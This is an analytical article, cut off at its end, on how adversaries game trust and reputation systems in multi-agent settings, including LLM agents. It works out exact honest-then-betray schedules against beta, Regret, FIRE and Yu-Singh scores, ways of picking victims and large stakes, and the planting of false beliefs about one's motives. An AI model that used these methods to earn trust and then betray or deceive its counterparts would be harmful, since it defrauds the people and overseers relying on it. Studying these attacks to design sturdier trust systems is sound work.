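# How adversaries that model other agents manipulate trust and reputation in multi-agent systems

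## Trust, reputation and models of other agents

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs, called agents, that act on their own but must interact to do their work. They may trade, share files, relay one another's messages or divide up a job. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011), in *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems*, treat a system as open when no agent knows the others' intentions. Cryptography can prove who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but it cannot prove that the message is true or that an identified seller will deliver the goods after being paid.

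Agents decide whom to trust much as people do with strangers, by remembering how earlier dealings went and asking others about their experiences. Research on trust and reputation turns this information into scores that help determine who gets work, money or data, which gives dishonest agents a reason to influence them. An agent that cheats at a fixed rate is easy to detect because its record soon shows the cheating. It is harder to guard against an adversary that works out how others form their judgements, behaves so as to earn a good one, and then exploits their reliance on it.

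Agents have more and more occasions to deal with strangers. Online marketplaces came first, with human buyers and sellers rating each other. Agents built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can use tools and have some freedom in how they carry out tasks. They can meet on platforms shared by several organisations, or through agent-to-agent protocols, which are common message formats that let one firm's agent find and instruct another's. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of robots from separate disaster agencies coordinating in real time and supply-chain agents from rival firms planning logistics together. Such teams can form as needed from members that nobody has vetted, and the owners may share no authority that could check identities. Each organisation also keeps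 its own logs, and legal and privacy rules make it hard to share them in full. This is a position paper that argues mostly from plausible scenarios, but its point about logs matters for reputation because it means there may be nobody who holds the full record of how a given agent has behaved.

### Trust and reputation

People use the word "trust" for at least two things. In *Trust and Reputation Systems*, Jøsang (2007) calls the first reliability trust and takes its definition from the sociologist Diego Gambetta. It is the subjective probability that another party will do something on which one's own welfare depends. The second, decision trust, is the willingness to depend on the other party in a particular situation. Jøsang illustrates the difference with a worn old rope hanging from a third-floor window. A sensible person would refuse to climb down it in a fire drill but would do so in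 a real fire, even though their opinion of the rope is the same in both cases.

For software agents, it is convenient to define trust as one agent's estimate of how another will behave, which the first agent uses to decide whether to rely on the second. A dishonest agent can influence the estimate and profit from the resulting decision. Trust also has a scope, so someone may trust a neighbour to look after a child but not to repair a car.

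Reputation is an estimate of an agent's reliability that pools the experience of many others. It usually informs trust, but the two can differ. Jøsang illustrates this with two sentences that both make sense, "I trust you because of your good reputation" and "I trust you despite your bad reputation." In the second, the speaker has private knowledge, usually first-hand, and gives it more weight than the general opinion. A trust score is the number a system uses to record either trust or reputation.

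It is important to distinguish the sources of evidence behind a score. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir separate direct interaction (I dealt with this agent), direct observation (I watched it deal with someone else) and witness information (someone told me about it). A witness is an agent that reports its experience of a third agent. Relying on a witness involves two separate judgements, which Jøsang explains with a car mechanic. Alice needs her car serviced and asks Bob, who recommends Eric. Alice has to trust Bob to know a good mechanic and to give his honest opinion. She also ends up trusting Eric to fix cars, which is a different kind of competence, so Bob may be an excellent person to ask even if he can't fix cars himself. Jøsang adds that witnesses should pass on only what they experienced themselves, because otherwise the same experience can be reported by several witnesses and look like several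 pieces of evidence.

Trust models differ widely in how honest they assume witnesses to be. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir use a scale with three levels: witnesses never cheat, though they may be mistaken; witnesses may hide or slant information but never lie; and witnesses may lie. Of the 25 models they classify on this scale, eleven, including eBay's, assume that witnesses never cheat.

### How a system keeps score

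A widely used trust score comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. Suppose that an agent behaves well with some fixed but unknown probability, and that before any dealings every value of that probability is equally likely. After r good outcomes and s bad ones, the rules of probability give a curve of more and less likely values, called a beta distribution, and the average of that curve is

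score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

An agent with no history has a score of 1/2. An agent with seven good outcomes and one bad one has a score of 8/10, or 0.8. The 1 added to the numerator and the 2 added to the denominator act as one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad outcome, so a newcomer can't reach a perfect score with a single honest sale.

A reputation score alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. One good outcome in two gives a score of 0.5, and so do a hundred in two hundred, although the second score warrants far more confidence. The width of the probability curve reflects this difference, which is lost when a system publishes only the average.

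Jøsang and Ismail turn individual trust into reputation by adding up everybody's r and everybody's s, provided the reports are independent. They also let a report count for less if its author has a poor reputation, and let a partly satisfactory dealing add half a point to each total. Feedback on a valuable transaction can carry more weight than feedback on a trivial one, so that many tiny sales do not dominate the result.

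The beta model assumes that an agent's probability of success is fixed. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) point out in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* that the model's predictions depend only on the number of past successes and failures, not their order. If an agent performed very well last year but has performed very badly since Monday, the model averages the two periods as though the agent's probability of success had not changed.

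The usual fix is a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the old totals each time a new outcome arrives. At 1, all outcomes count equally, and at 0, only the latest counts. ElSalamouny and colleagues give an example with a factor of 0.5. After five good outcomes, the plain score is 6/7, or about 0.86, while the score with forgetting is about 0.75 because the earlier successes count for less. One bad outcome then lowers the plain score to 0.75 and the score with forgetting to just under 0.5, which is close to the score of an agent with no history.

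This makes the score more responsive, but it limits how much history counts. With a forgetting factor λ, the total weight of past outcomes cannot exceed 1/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.9 the limit is ten outcomes, so even an agent with ten thousand flawless dealings cannot score above 11/12. At λ = 0.5 the limit is two outcomes, and the highest possible score is 3/4. The score also recovers quickly. If the agent in the example follows its one bad act with three good ones, its score returns to about 0.72, close to its previous level.

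No setting of the factor suits everyone. In *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru describe a trade-off between resisting agents that alternate between good and bad conduct and accepting newcomers or agents that have reformed. A strict system also punishes honest agents for bad luck, such as a temporary network fault that makes them look unreliable. ElSalamouny and colleagues add that the literature of the time offered no principled way to choose the factor.

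Pooling ratings is harder when no central office collects them. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, addresses this problem for file-sharing networks in which some members hand out fake files. Each member scores every other member it has dealt with by subtracting bad downloads from good ones, sets negative scores to zero, and scales the rest to add up to one. This scaling prevents members from inflating a friend's standing by claiming a million good downloads. The algorithm then weights each member's praise by that member's own standing, which itself depends on the praise it receives, and repeats the calculation until the numbers settle. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, this took fewer than ten rounds. A ring of cheats could still praise only one another and trap all the standing inside the ring, so each round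 also gives a fixed share of weight to a few members that the system trusts from the outset, such as the network's designers. In simulations, the method reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of members were working together to subvert it. Kamvar and colleagues state that they assume members who are honest about files are also likely to be honest in their ratings.

### Theory of mind and its depth

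None of these scores records why an agent behaves as it does. People routinely infer such reasons using theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. Depth of mentalising is the number of levels of "I think that you think" that an agent can represent.

Suppose Anna wants to borrow Ben's car next month. With no mentalising, she drives as she always does. With one level, she realises that Ben thinks she is careless, because he once saw her scrape a gatepost, so she drives carefully whenever he is in the car. With two levels, she realises that Ben knows she wants the car and may suspect that she is driving carefully to impress him, so doing it in front of him does little to win his trust. She does better to drive carefully when Ben is away and a mutual friend is in the car, since the friend will probably tell him.

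We can't tell from the story whether Anna is dishonest. She may really have become a better driver and want Ben to know it. The same ability works equally well for honest reassurance and for manipulation, which makes manipulation harder to detect.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) formalizes this kind of reasoning, using a framework that dates from 2005. It starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of a single agent that cannot see the state of the world directly. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible states, updates them after each observation, and picks the action with the best expected reward over time.

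The running example is a game with two doors. One door hides a prize worth 10, and the other hides a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. The player can open a door or lose 1 to listen for growls, which come from the correct side 85% of the time. With only one turn left, opening a door has a higher expected payoff than listening only if the player is more than 90% sure where the tiger is.

In the two-player version of the tiger game, the tiger's position is redrawn at random whenever anyone opens a door, and each player hears the other's door creak with 90% accuracy. A plain POMDP has to treat the second player as noise, as if doors sometimes opened by themselves, so it can never learn anything about that player. In an interactive POMDP, the agent plans over both the state of the world and possible models of the other player, which cover what that player may believe about the tiger, what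 it wants and how it chooses. After each turn, the agent works out what the other player probably did under each model, then what that player probably heard and how that will have changed its beliefs.

In the framework, an agent cannot directly observe or change another agent's beliefs. It can only influence them through actions that the other agent notices and reasons about. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi adopt these restrictions to respect the agents' independence, but they also describe an adversary's position quite well, since an adversary can gain an observer's trust only by supplying evidence.

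Agents' beliefs about each other's beliefs could nest forever, which would be impossible to compute, so in practice the framework stops at a fixed depth. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world, a level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, and so on. The computation grows exponentially with depth. If an agent considers M possible models of the other agent at every level, planning at level l requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. An agent that stops at some depth may also fail to predict an opponent that goes deeper.

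The framework also allows very simple models of other agents, which include no beliefs or goals. In one of them, fictitious play, the observer assumes that the other agent picks its actions at fixed but unknown rates, and learns those rates by counting. With only two actions, good and bad, this amounts to the beta trust score. An observer that relies on such a score is therefore using one of the shallowest models of other agents available, and an adversary needs only a single level of mentalising to reason more deeply than the observer does. If the formula is public, the adversary can calculate how many good acts it needs to reach a given level of trust.

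### Four kinds of adversary

One useful way to sort adversaries is by what their conduct depends on.

A *static malicious agent* acts without regard to its observers. It may cheat one time in ten, or always corrupt one type of file, whether others think well of it or badly. A *scripted adversary* follows a preset schedule of honest and dishonest acts, such as ninety honest sales and then ten fakes. It is a special case of the static agent, because its schedule also ignores observers. It is worth naming separately because a schedule with a long honest opening looks just like an agent that deliberately gains its victims' trust before cheating them, even though the scripted adversary would follow the same schedule if nobody had come to trust it.

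An *adaptive adversary* changes its behaviour in response to results it observes, such as its own trust score. It behaves well when the score falls and cheats again when the score recovers, and it can do this without knowing why the score changes. A *belief-modelling adversary* predicts how its actions will change other agents' beliefs and chooses its actions accordingly. This requires a theory of mind, though perhaps a narrow one.

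Some models of changing behaviour go beyond a fixed rate but still cover only the simpler kinds of change. ElSalamouny and colleagues describe agents by hidden Markov models, in which an agent moves by chance between internal states that outsiders cannot see. In one of their examples, the agent behaves well for long stretches, with a 1% chance at each step of leaving that state, and then enters a second state where it fails 95% of the time. This suits a machine that breaks down now and then. But the chance of moving depends only on the agent's current state, not on the observer's opinion, so the model does not cover an agent that turns bad because the observer has come to trust it.

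### Three agents with the same record

Take three agents, each with nine good acts followed by one bad one.

- The first is merely unreliable. It means no harm and fails one time in ten.
- The second has a timetable on which every tenth act is harmful.
- The third wants to do harm once others trust it. It watches its published beta score and behaves well until the score rises above 0.9.

After eight good acts that third score is exactly 0.9, and after nine it is 10/11, or about 0.91. So the tenth act is a betrayal, meaning a harmful act that earlier trust made possible. Jøsang and Ismail describe a similar real case, in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from rating each other and partly from earlier honest sales.

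All three agents now score 10/12, or 0.83. A forgetting factor of 0.9 lowers all three scores to about 0.77, because the bad act is recent. The order of events does not help much to tell the agents apart either. An agent that fails one time in ten produces this exact sequence with a probability of about 4%, whereas the timetable produces it every time. However, the observer did not know beforehand which timetable to look for. If the single bad act could have been scheduled for any of the ten places, the sequence has a probability of 10% under a timetable, only about 2.6 times the probability for the agent that fails one time in ten. The record cannot distinguish the timetable from the betrayal, because both predict it perfectly.

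The agents follow different rules in choosing their next acts. The first will behave well on its next act with a probability of 0.9. The second will certainly behave well until its twentieth act. The third will behave well until it is back above its threshold. A score of 0.83 is a fair, though slightly low, estimate for the first agent. For the other two, it is a kind of average across situations in which they deliberately behave differently.

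The agents also differ in how they would have responded if a witness had filed one mistaken complaint about each of them early on. The unreliable agent would still fail one time in ten, and the agent with the timetable would still do harm on its tenth act. The third agent would stay honest for twice as long, because by the beta formula it would need eighteen good acts instead of nine before its score passed 0.9. Only the third agent's conduct depends on what others think of it, and nobody could have learned that from the original ten acts.

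As described, this third agent is adaptive because it reads its score and reacts to it. A belief-modelling adversary could produce the same ten acts, and the simplest way to tell the two apart would be to stop publishing the score. The adaptive agent would then have to rely on rougher signs, such as how many customers it still gets. The belief-modelling adversary could continue as before, because it tracks what the observer has seen and can infer what the observer must have concluded. In practice, after enough trial and error, an adaptive agent might treat familiar observers just as though it understood them, and the difference would show only when it met a new kind of observer.

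## Building trust in order to betray it

An agent can exploit a trust score without accomplices or false reports. It behaves well often enough that others rely on it, and badly when it gains the most from doing so. For the beta score, we can calculate exactly how often it must behave well.

### How much betrayal a threshold allows

Suppose an observer deals with any agent whose beta score is at least 0.8. For an agent with r good acts and s bad ones, that condition works out as

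r ≥ 4s + 3

So the agent needs three good acts to reach the threshold, and four more per betrayal to stay there. For the first three, others have to deal with it while its score is still below the threshold. If it behaves well seven times and then betrays, its score is 8/10. It can then repeat a cycle of four good acts and one betrayal forever, and its score after each betrayal will be exactly 0.8.

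In general, an observer with threshold T tolerates a lasting betrayal rate of 1 − T, which is one act in ten at 0.9 and one in twenty at 0.95. The score is accurate as an estimate, since an agent that betrays one time in five does behave well four times in five, but the agent chooses when to betray.

The agent can also build up a long record of honest acts before it starts betraying. After 403 honest acts, it could betray a hundred times in a row and still have a score of exactly 0.8.

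A forgetting factor prevents that. With a factor of 0.9 and a long record, the weights of all past acts add up to ten, and the score stays at 0.8 or above as long as betrayals account for no more than 1.4 of that total. Because older betrayals count for less, an agent that betrays at every twelfth act carries a betrayal weight of about 1.39 just after each betrayal, which is barely within the limit. Betraying at every eleventh act would raise the weight to 1.46, which exceeds it. The betrayal rate an agent can sustain therefore falls from one in five acts to one in twelve, and two betrayals in a row would lower the score of even an agent with no earlier betrayals to 0.76.

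But the forgetting factor also makes old betrayals count for less. Under the plain count, an agent with a hundred betrayals needs 403 good acts to reach 0.8. With the forgetting factor, 19 are enough, even for an agent that has only ever betrayed.

The comparison so far treats every act as equally valuable. If an honest act earns 1 and a betrayal earns 100, an honest agent earns 5 in five acts, while a cheat that betrays once after every four honest acts earns 104. With forgetting, the cheat earns 111 in twelve acts against the honest agent's 12, so its advantage shrinks from about twentyfold to about ninefold. Most of that advantage comes from counting a betrayal worth 100 as a single bad act. If outcomes are weighted by their value, which Jøsang and Ismail's system permits, the cheat needs 400 honest acts to make up for each betrayal. It then earns 500 in 401 acts, only a quarter more than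 an honest agent.

### Cheating in a simulated market

The observer in this example applies a formula to one agent at a time. In a real market, a cheat also has to win customers from honest sellers, and buyers warn each other. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, simulated such a market to test whether cheating would still be profitable.

Kerr and Cohen's market had 1,000 products, most of them cheap, and 100 buyers. There were 750 sellers, of whom 250 were honest, 250 cheated at random half the time, and 250 used whichever attack was under study. All sellers charged the same price for the same product, and a quarter of the price was profit. A seller that took the money and shipped nothing kept the whole price, so it earned four times as much per sale as an honest one. Buyers paid first and learned 14 days later whether the seller had cheated them. Other conditions favored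 the trust systems. Buyers always reported honestly, and where a system used reports, every buyer received all of them.

They tested five systems. In Tran and Cohen's, a buyer learns only from its own purchases. The beta reputation system adds up everybody's reports. TRAVOS uses the same formula, but a buyer relies on its own record once it is confident enough in that record. Otherwise, the buyer asks witnesses and discounts those whose information has been poor. Yu and Singh's system measures lack of evidence separately and passes questions along a network of neighbours. In Basic Trunits, sellers need units of trust to make a sale, and the market operator holds those units in escrow until the buyer reports back.

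The table shows a cheating seller's average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, over the second half of a 1,000-day run. Values above 100 mean that cheating was more profitable than honesty.

| Conduct | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cheating | 121.9 | 62.9 | 57.6 | 82.4 | 0.0 |
| Reputation lag | 138.7 | 59.2 | 73.8 | 269.7 | 101.2 |
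| Re-entry | 5,573.4 | 229.0 | 310.0 | 263.4 | 291.7 |
| Value imbalance | 146.3 | 126.2 | 225.1 | 199.9 | 35.3 |
| Proliferation | 332.2 | 307.3 | 318.0 | 491.8 | 520.6 |
| Combined attacks | 6,765.1 | 288.3 | 613.0 | 723.4 | 577.7 |

Designers usually test against random cheating, and four of the five systems handle it well. Tran and Cohen's does not, because a buyer on its own can't learn enough about so many products and a set of sellers that keeps changing.

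In the *reputation lag* attack, a seller is honest for 45 days, cheats for the next 15, before news of the first cheating arrives, then abandons its accounts and opens new ones. The beta system and TRAVOS resisted this better than Kerr and Cohen had expected. The attack worked the first time, but by the second, buyers apparently knew enough honest sellers and preferred them to newcomers.

*Re-entry* drops the honest phase. The seller opens an account, cheats for a while, then abandons it and opens another. This attack beat every system, including the two that had resisted the lag attack. Kerr and Cohen attribute this largely to the fact that a seller that never means to ship anything can advertise all 1,000 products, including those it could not supply, which makes honest sellers hard to find. Buyers then fail to learn whom they can trust, and what they learn about the cheats is useless because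 the accounts soon disappear.

*Value imbalance* is closest to the threshold example. The seller is honest on small sales and cheats on large ones, while keeping the ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a fixed minimum. This attack worked against every system except Basic Trunits, where trust rises and falls in proportion to the value of the sale.

TRAVOS did much worse here than the beta system, although both use the same formula. Kerr and Cohen offer two explanations. First, TRAVOS buyers are slow to believe witnesses, which is a handicap when all the witnesses are telling the truth. Second, a buyer stops listening to others once it has enough experience of a seller, so when the seller starts cheating, its regular customers are the last to find out, because each has to discover it alone.

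In *Proliferation*, a seller offers the same product through many accounts. If an honest seller with one account competes against a seller with nine, and the buyer picks at random among equally rated offers, the second seller gets 90% of the sales. Even when it cheats no buyers, the seller using this strategy earns three to five times as much as an honest seller.

Kerr and Cohen also tested a combined attack, running every attack except proliferation at once on separate accounts. They left proliferation out because its success alone would have made the results meaningless. A failed attack costs the seller nothing in this market because buyers simply ignore the account, while the accounts that succeed make money. The seller therefore doesn't need to know which trust system it is facing. Against TRAVOS, the combined attack earned 613% of honest profit. Random cheating earned only 57.6%, so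 a test limited to random cheats would have suggested that honesty was more profitable.

These attackers all followed fixed rules, such as 45 days of honesty and 15 of cheating. None of them modelled what buyers would believe or reacted to its own scores. Kerr and Cohen picked the numbers in the rules because they seemed reasonable, and never tuned them, even by hand. A cleverer attacker could presumably earn more in the same market.

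The exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern. Each comes from a single run, though Kerr and Cohen report that results varied little between runs. Two-thirds of the sellers were dishonest, which is a high proportion, but Kerr and Cohen argue that successful cheating attracts more cheats and that protection against cheating should not fail when cheating is common. The highest percentages are also partly a result of dividing by honest sellers' profit, which shrinks when an attack crowds those sellers out of the market. Even so, every system lost to at least three of the four individual attacks, under the best conditions its designers could have asked for.

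### Cyclic cheating

A simulation can show that an attack works with particular settings, but not whether better settings would have stopped it. In *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (2010), Salehi-Abari and White answered this question mathematically for one kind of attack. Their "con-man" behaves well until its trust score reaches a threshold it has chosen, betrays once, then rebuilds its score to the threshold and repeats the cycle. If the number of good acts it needs in each cycle never exceeds some fixed limit, the con-man can continue forever.

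In beta-type models with threshold T, the con-man needs T/(1 − T) good acts per betrayal. This is four at a threshold of 0.8, as in the worked example, and 19 at 0.95. In *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*, Salehi-Abari and White simplify their proof for these models by assuming that the score is exactly at the threshold when the con-man betrays, and they note that this needs more study. For the plain beta score with a threshold of 0.8, the condition r ≥ 4s + 3 gives the same rate without that assumption.

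The Regret and FIRE models average past ratings and give recent ones more weight. Their scores run from −1 to 1, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 0.9 on the beta scale. At that threshold, Regret never requires more than nine good acts per betrayal. FIRE requires between about 4.4 and 7.8 for the settings Salehi-Abari and White tried, depending on how quickly it discounts old ratings.

An earlier model by Yu and Singh raises trust after a good act by a fixed share of the remaining distance to full trust, and lowers it by a larger amount after a bad one. The number of good acts the con-man needs to recover from a bad one depends only on the sizes of these steps, whatever trust threshold the con-man picks. With a gain of 0.1 and a loss of 0.2, the number is 2.1, or three in practice. With a gain of 0.025 and a loss of 0.35, it rises to 17. A designer can raise the number by choosing a smaller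 gain or a larger loss, but no setting makes it grow from one cycle to the next.

The four models differ in what the attacker has to know. It needs no inside knowledge to exploit Regret and the beta models, because the number of good acts required follows from the threshold it has chosen for itself. It has to know the step sizes to exploit Yu and Singh's model. Salehi-Abari and White contradict themselves about FIRE. Their introduction lists it among the models that an attacker can exploit without knowing the parameters, but their theorem lists it among those whose parameters the attacker must know. Their formula supports the introduction. At a threshold of 0.8, it gives at most nine good acts whatever FIRE's parameters are, so an attacker that always performs nine does not need to know them.

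Of the models they studied, only their own, AER, resists this strategy. It starts from Yu and Singh's rule but changes the step sizes after every betrayal, so that from then on good acts raise trust less and bad acts lower it more. With an initial gain of 0.1, an initial loss of 0.2 and a moderate rate of change, their formula requires 4 good acts to recover from the first betrayal, then 8, 15, 30 and 66 for the next four. An agent that repeats a fixed cycle of good acts and betrayals therefore cannot keep regaining the trust it loses.

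But "resists" has a narrow meaning here, because a patient enough con-man can still win back its standing every time. If a betrayal earns 100 and a good act earns 1, those first five cycles bring in 623 over 128 acts, so AER would stop the cheating from lasting, but the con-man would still have profited. An honest agent that suffers five accidents has to perform the same 66 good acts. The step sizes are also tied to an account, so a con-man that can open a new one presumably starts again at 4.

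Because the required number is fixed in the vulnerable models, an agent can carry out the attack without watching its score. It can calculate the number once, or overestimate it a little, and then follow a schedule. The theorems therefore explain why the crude schedules in Kerr and Cohen's market did so well. They also show that an adversary gains little from intelligence when the observer follows a simple published formula.

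### When an enemy tells the truth

Observers in economic models usually know that the other party may have bad motives, and they take this into account when interpreting its conduct. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studies someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and whose reliability can be learned only from their actions. That person benefits from building a reputation for reliability, for instance by regularly supplying accurate and valuable information. Sobel uses this to explain why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. The same theory describes when the person gains more by using that reputation to betray the other's trust.

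An enemy can have good reason to tell the truth for a long time. Suppose an adviser wants to harm a client, and the client will stop listening after the first lie. On most days a lie would gain the adviser 1 unit, but on one day in twenty something important comes up and a lie would gain it 100. Each night there is a 1% chance that the arrangement ends for other reasons. If the adviser loses nothing by telling the truth, waiting for the next important day is worth about 83 units to it. That is more than it would gain by lying on an ordinary day but less than it would gain on an important one, so it tells the truth until the first important day and then lies.

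Until an important day comes, a hostile adviser's record is identical to a friend's. The enemy is honest on ordinary days only because little is at stake, so the client can't use those days to predict how it will behave on important ones. A client who realises this will be wary of all advice on important days, so even a true friend will be ignored when its advice matters most. The client could also start with small stakes and raise them slowly. This exposes impatient enemies early, but an enemy willing to wait will pass every small test.

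*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows how little doubt is needed for such mimicry to work. In its classic model, a chain store faces a series of possible competitors, say 100, each in a different town. A competitor gains 0.5 if it opens a shop and the store tolerates it, and loses 0.5 if the store starts a price war. Price wars also hurt the store. If everyone knows this, the store will tolerate the last competitor, because there is nobody left to deter. Fighting the second-to-last competitor would therefore not deter the last, so the store tolerates that one too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first.

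Now suppose the competitors see a 1% chance that this store is the kind that always fights. A competitor stays out as long as that chance is greater than 0.5 raised to the power of the number of towns left, including its own. With seven towns left, this threshold is 0.8%, so the first 94 competitors stay out. An ordinary store therefore deters all 94 without fighting a price war, although it would have fought if one of them had entered. Its reputation starts to fail only in the last six towns.

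The store's reputation is for toughness, but the same reasoning applies to honesty. As long as observers believe that a few agents are honest by nature, a dishonest agent can gain by imitating them and delaying its betrayal until near the end. Kerr and Cohen list this as the exit problem, in which a seller about to leave the market no longer needs its good reputation, and they consider it extremely hard to combat.

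Kreps and Wilson assume that everyone knows when the game ends, that each competitor sees all earlier events without error, and that the store gains more from keeping competitors out than it loses in a price war. Their observers must also know what each kind of store would gain and lose, and few software agents have that much information.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) reach a result less favorable to the adversary in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*. In their model, the game never ends and observers see only noisy signals of what the long-lived player has done. For example, a seller's good work might arrive damaged. Over a short time, this noise can help a cheat, who can blame an occasional betrayal on bad luck. But if the player's type never changes, and a dishonest player would not choose to act honestly once observers trusted it completely, then observers eventually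 become almost certain that the dishonest player is not honest by nature.

The rough reasoning is that observers who were convinced the agent was honest would put bad signals down to chance and stop reacting to them. The agent could then betray them without being punished, so it would do so more often. That would produce more bad signals than chance would explain, and observers who understand the agent's incentives would eventually notice. The theorem requires that signals statistically distinguish good conduct from bad, and that every signal is possible whatever the agent does.

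This result seems to contradict the example of the agent that betrays one time in five forever. The two differ because observers in the theorem compare the record with what a dishonest agent would do in the same position, whereas the beta score only counts good and bad outcomes. The theorem also gives no useful limit on how long "eventually" is, and the agent may have taken what it wanted long before then. The result therefore offers little protection against an adversary that is waiting for a single large betrayal or that can come back under a new name.

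### Choosing the moment, the victim and the stake

A fixed schedule of good and bad acts can work even if the adversary has no model of its observers, but only as long as they happen to be the kind that the schedule suits. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) draws a distinction that helps explain why an adversary might still model them. Whether a message is a lie depends on its accepted meaning and not on a model of how the audience will respond, but judging whether it deceives requires a model of how the audience interprets it.

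An agent that models how others judge it can choose when to betray them. It can tell how many betrayals its reputation will withstand, whether a second one in a row would ruin it, and when it has nothing to gain by building trust. Hazard and Singh (2009), in *Reputation Dynamics and Convergence*, gave a simulated agent full knowledge of how a trust score would change and let it search through every sequence of good and bad acts up to a certain length. In each round, the agent could give up some of its own payoff to do its partner a favour, and the partner then rewarded it according to its score. When the reward rose in direct proportion to a beta score, the agent never did a favour and used up the reputation it started with, whereas a scripted adversary would have gone on earning trust at a loss. Presumably one more good act changed a score based on ten earlier ones too little to make up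 for the payoff the agent would have lost.

When Hazard and Singh changed the payoff so that even a middling reputation score earned most of the reward, more patient agents ended up with better reputations. So a strategic agent's conduct can depend on both how others calculate a score and how they reward it, and a fixed timetable for betrayal doesn't account for either.

The choice of victim matters when observers keep separate records. If one observer has had twenty good dealings with the agent and another has had three, and both require a beta score of at least 0.8, the agent can betray the first observer four times without losing its trust, but would lose the second's after one betrayal. It therefore does best to betray the observer that trusts it most, at least while the two don't share records. If they do, it also matters whose complaint the others will believe. In a system like TRAVOS,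 where buyers stop consulting witnesses once they have enough experience of their own, an agent that understood this could cheat one experienced buyer after another.

Choosing the *stake* takes less understanding, and the value-imbalance attackers did it by looking at the price, but the gain can still be large. Suppose five of 500 deals are worth 100 each and the rest are worth 1 each. The threshold of 0.8 allows 99 betrayals. If the agent spreads them evenly across the deals, it can expect to take about 197. If it includes all five large deals, it takes 594. A model of the other agents also lets it estimate how much trust it will lose with each betrayal, and whether a better opportunity is likely to arise before the trust runs out.

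It is hard to tell from these experiments how much modelling other agents helps an adversary in practice. Kerr and Cohen's attackers did no modelling, and Hazard and Singh's agent modelled others extensively but never competed with a scripted one. Where the score is public and its formula is simple, an adversary can probably get most of the benefit by calculating how its actions will change the score. Modelling should matter more when scores are private, when observers differ, or when an observer wonders why a stranger has been so consistently helpful, because then the adversary also has to shape what the observer believes about its motives.

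## Planting false beliefs about one's own motives

A count of good and bad acts is not enough to tell an observer why a stranger is being helpful. To infer the motive, the observer can list the kinds of agent the stranger might be and, after each act, shift its confidence towards the kinds most likely to have acted that way. An adversary that understands this process can choose its acts to shape what the observer concludes.

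Alon, Schulz and colleagues show this with a simulated shop in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023). A buyer walks to one of two stalls and takes an apple or an orange. The seller sees the choice, guesses which fruit the buyer prefers, and sets prices for a second purchase. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the distances to the two stalls and the two prices.

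Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. After subtracting 1 per step, the buyer gets 0.5 from the orange and −0.5 from the apple, so a buyer that ignores the seller fetches the orange. A seller that expects such buyers infers that the orange is worth at least 9 to this one and charges about 9. A buyer that models the seller takes the apple instead, so the seller concludes only that the apple is worth at least 1. If all preferences were equally likely beforehand and nobody makes random mistakes (the simulated players sometimes do), the seller's best price for the orange is now 4.75. The buyer gave up 1 at the first stage and saved 4.25 at the second.

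Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, break this kind of manoeuvre into steps. The deceiver's act changes what the victim believes about it. The new belief changes the victim's policy, meaning its rule for choosing what to do. The new policy changes the victim's next act, which in turn changes what the deceiver earns. In their formula, the steps multiply:

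effect on the victim's next act = (change in belief per act of the deceiver) × (change in policy per change in belief) × (change in the victim's act per change in policy)

Because this is a product, the manipulation fails if any factor is zero. For instance, the victim may draw no conclusion from the act, or may do the same thing whatever it concludes. A seller that expects the trick with the apple ignores the purchase of a nearby fruit and prices both fruits at 5. This protects the seller from a false belief, but it still doesn't know what the buyer likes. The buyer in the example gets an orange worth 9.5 for 5.

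### When a policy counts as deceptive

Alon and colleagues call a policy deceptive if it meets three conditions. An agent's "type" here covers what it wants and what it believes.

- Over the whole interaction, the policy pays the deceiver at least as well as any other: V(deceptive policy) ≥ V(any other policy).
- For some stretch of rounds, the victim considers a false type at least as likely as the true one: P(false type | history) ≥ P(true type | history).
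- The victim earns less than it expected: actual reward − expected reward < 0.

Alon and colleagues' last condition compares the victim's reward with the reward it expected, given its false belief. Ideally, the comparison would use what the victim would have earned if it had seen through the deception, but the victim can't know that figure. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, they treat the shortfall between expected and actual reward as the deceiver's exact advantage.

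Their verbal definition also requires the deceiver to install the false belief knowingly, but none of the three formulas measures knowledge. A scripted adversary could satisfy all three if its schedule happened to suit its victim. The deceiver differs in that it chose its policy by simulating the victim, which an observer can't infer from the rewards.

If the deceiver's true type is not among the victim's hypotheses, the victim gives it a probability of zero, and the inequality in the condition about false types holds whatever the deceiver does, even if it is honest. In their example, Alon and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the victim's belief in a false type with its belief in the deceiver's actual preferences.

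### A generous opening

That example is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed. If it refuses, both get nothing for that round.

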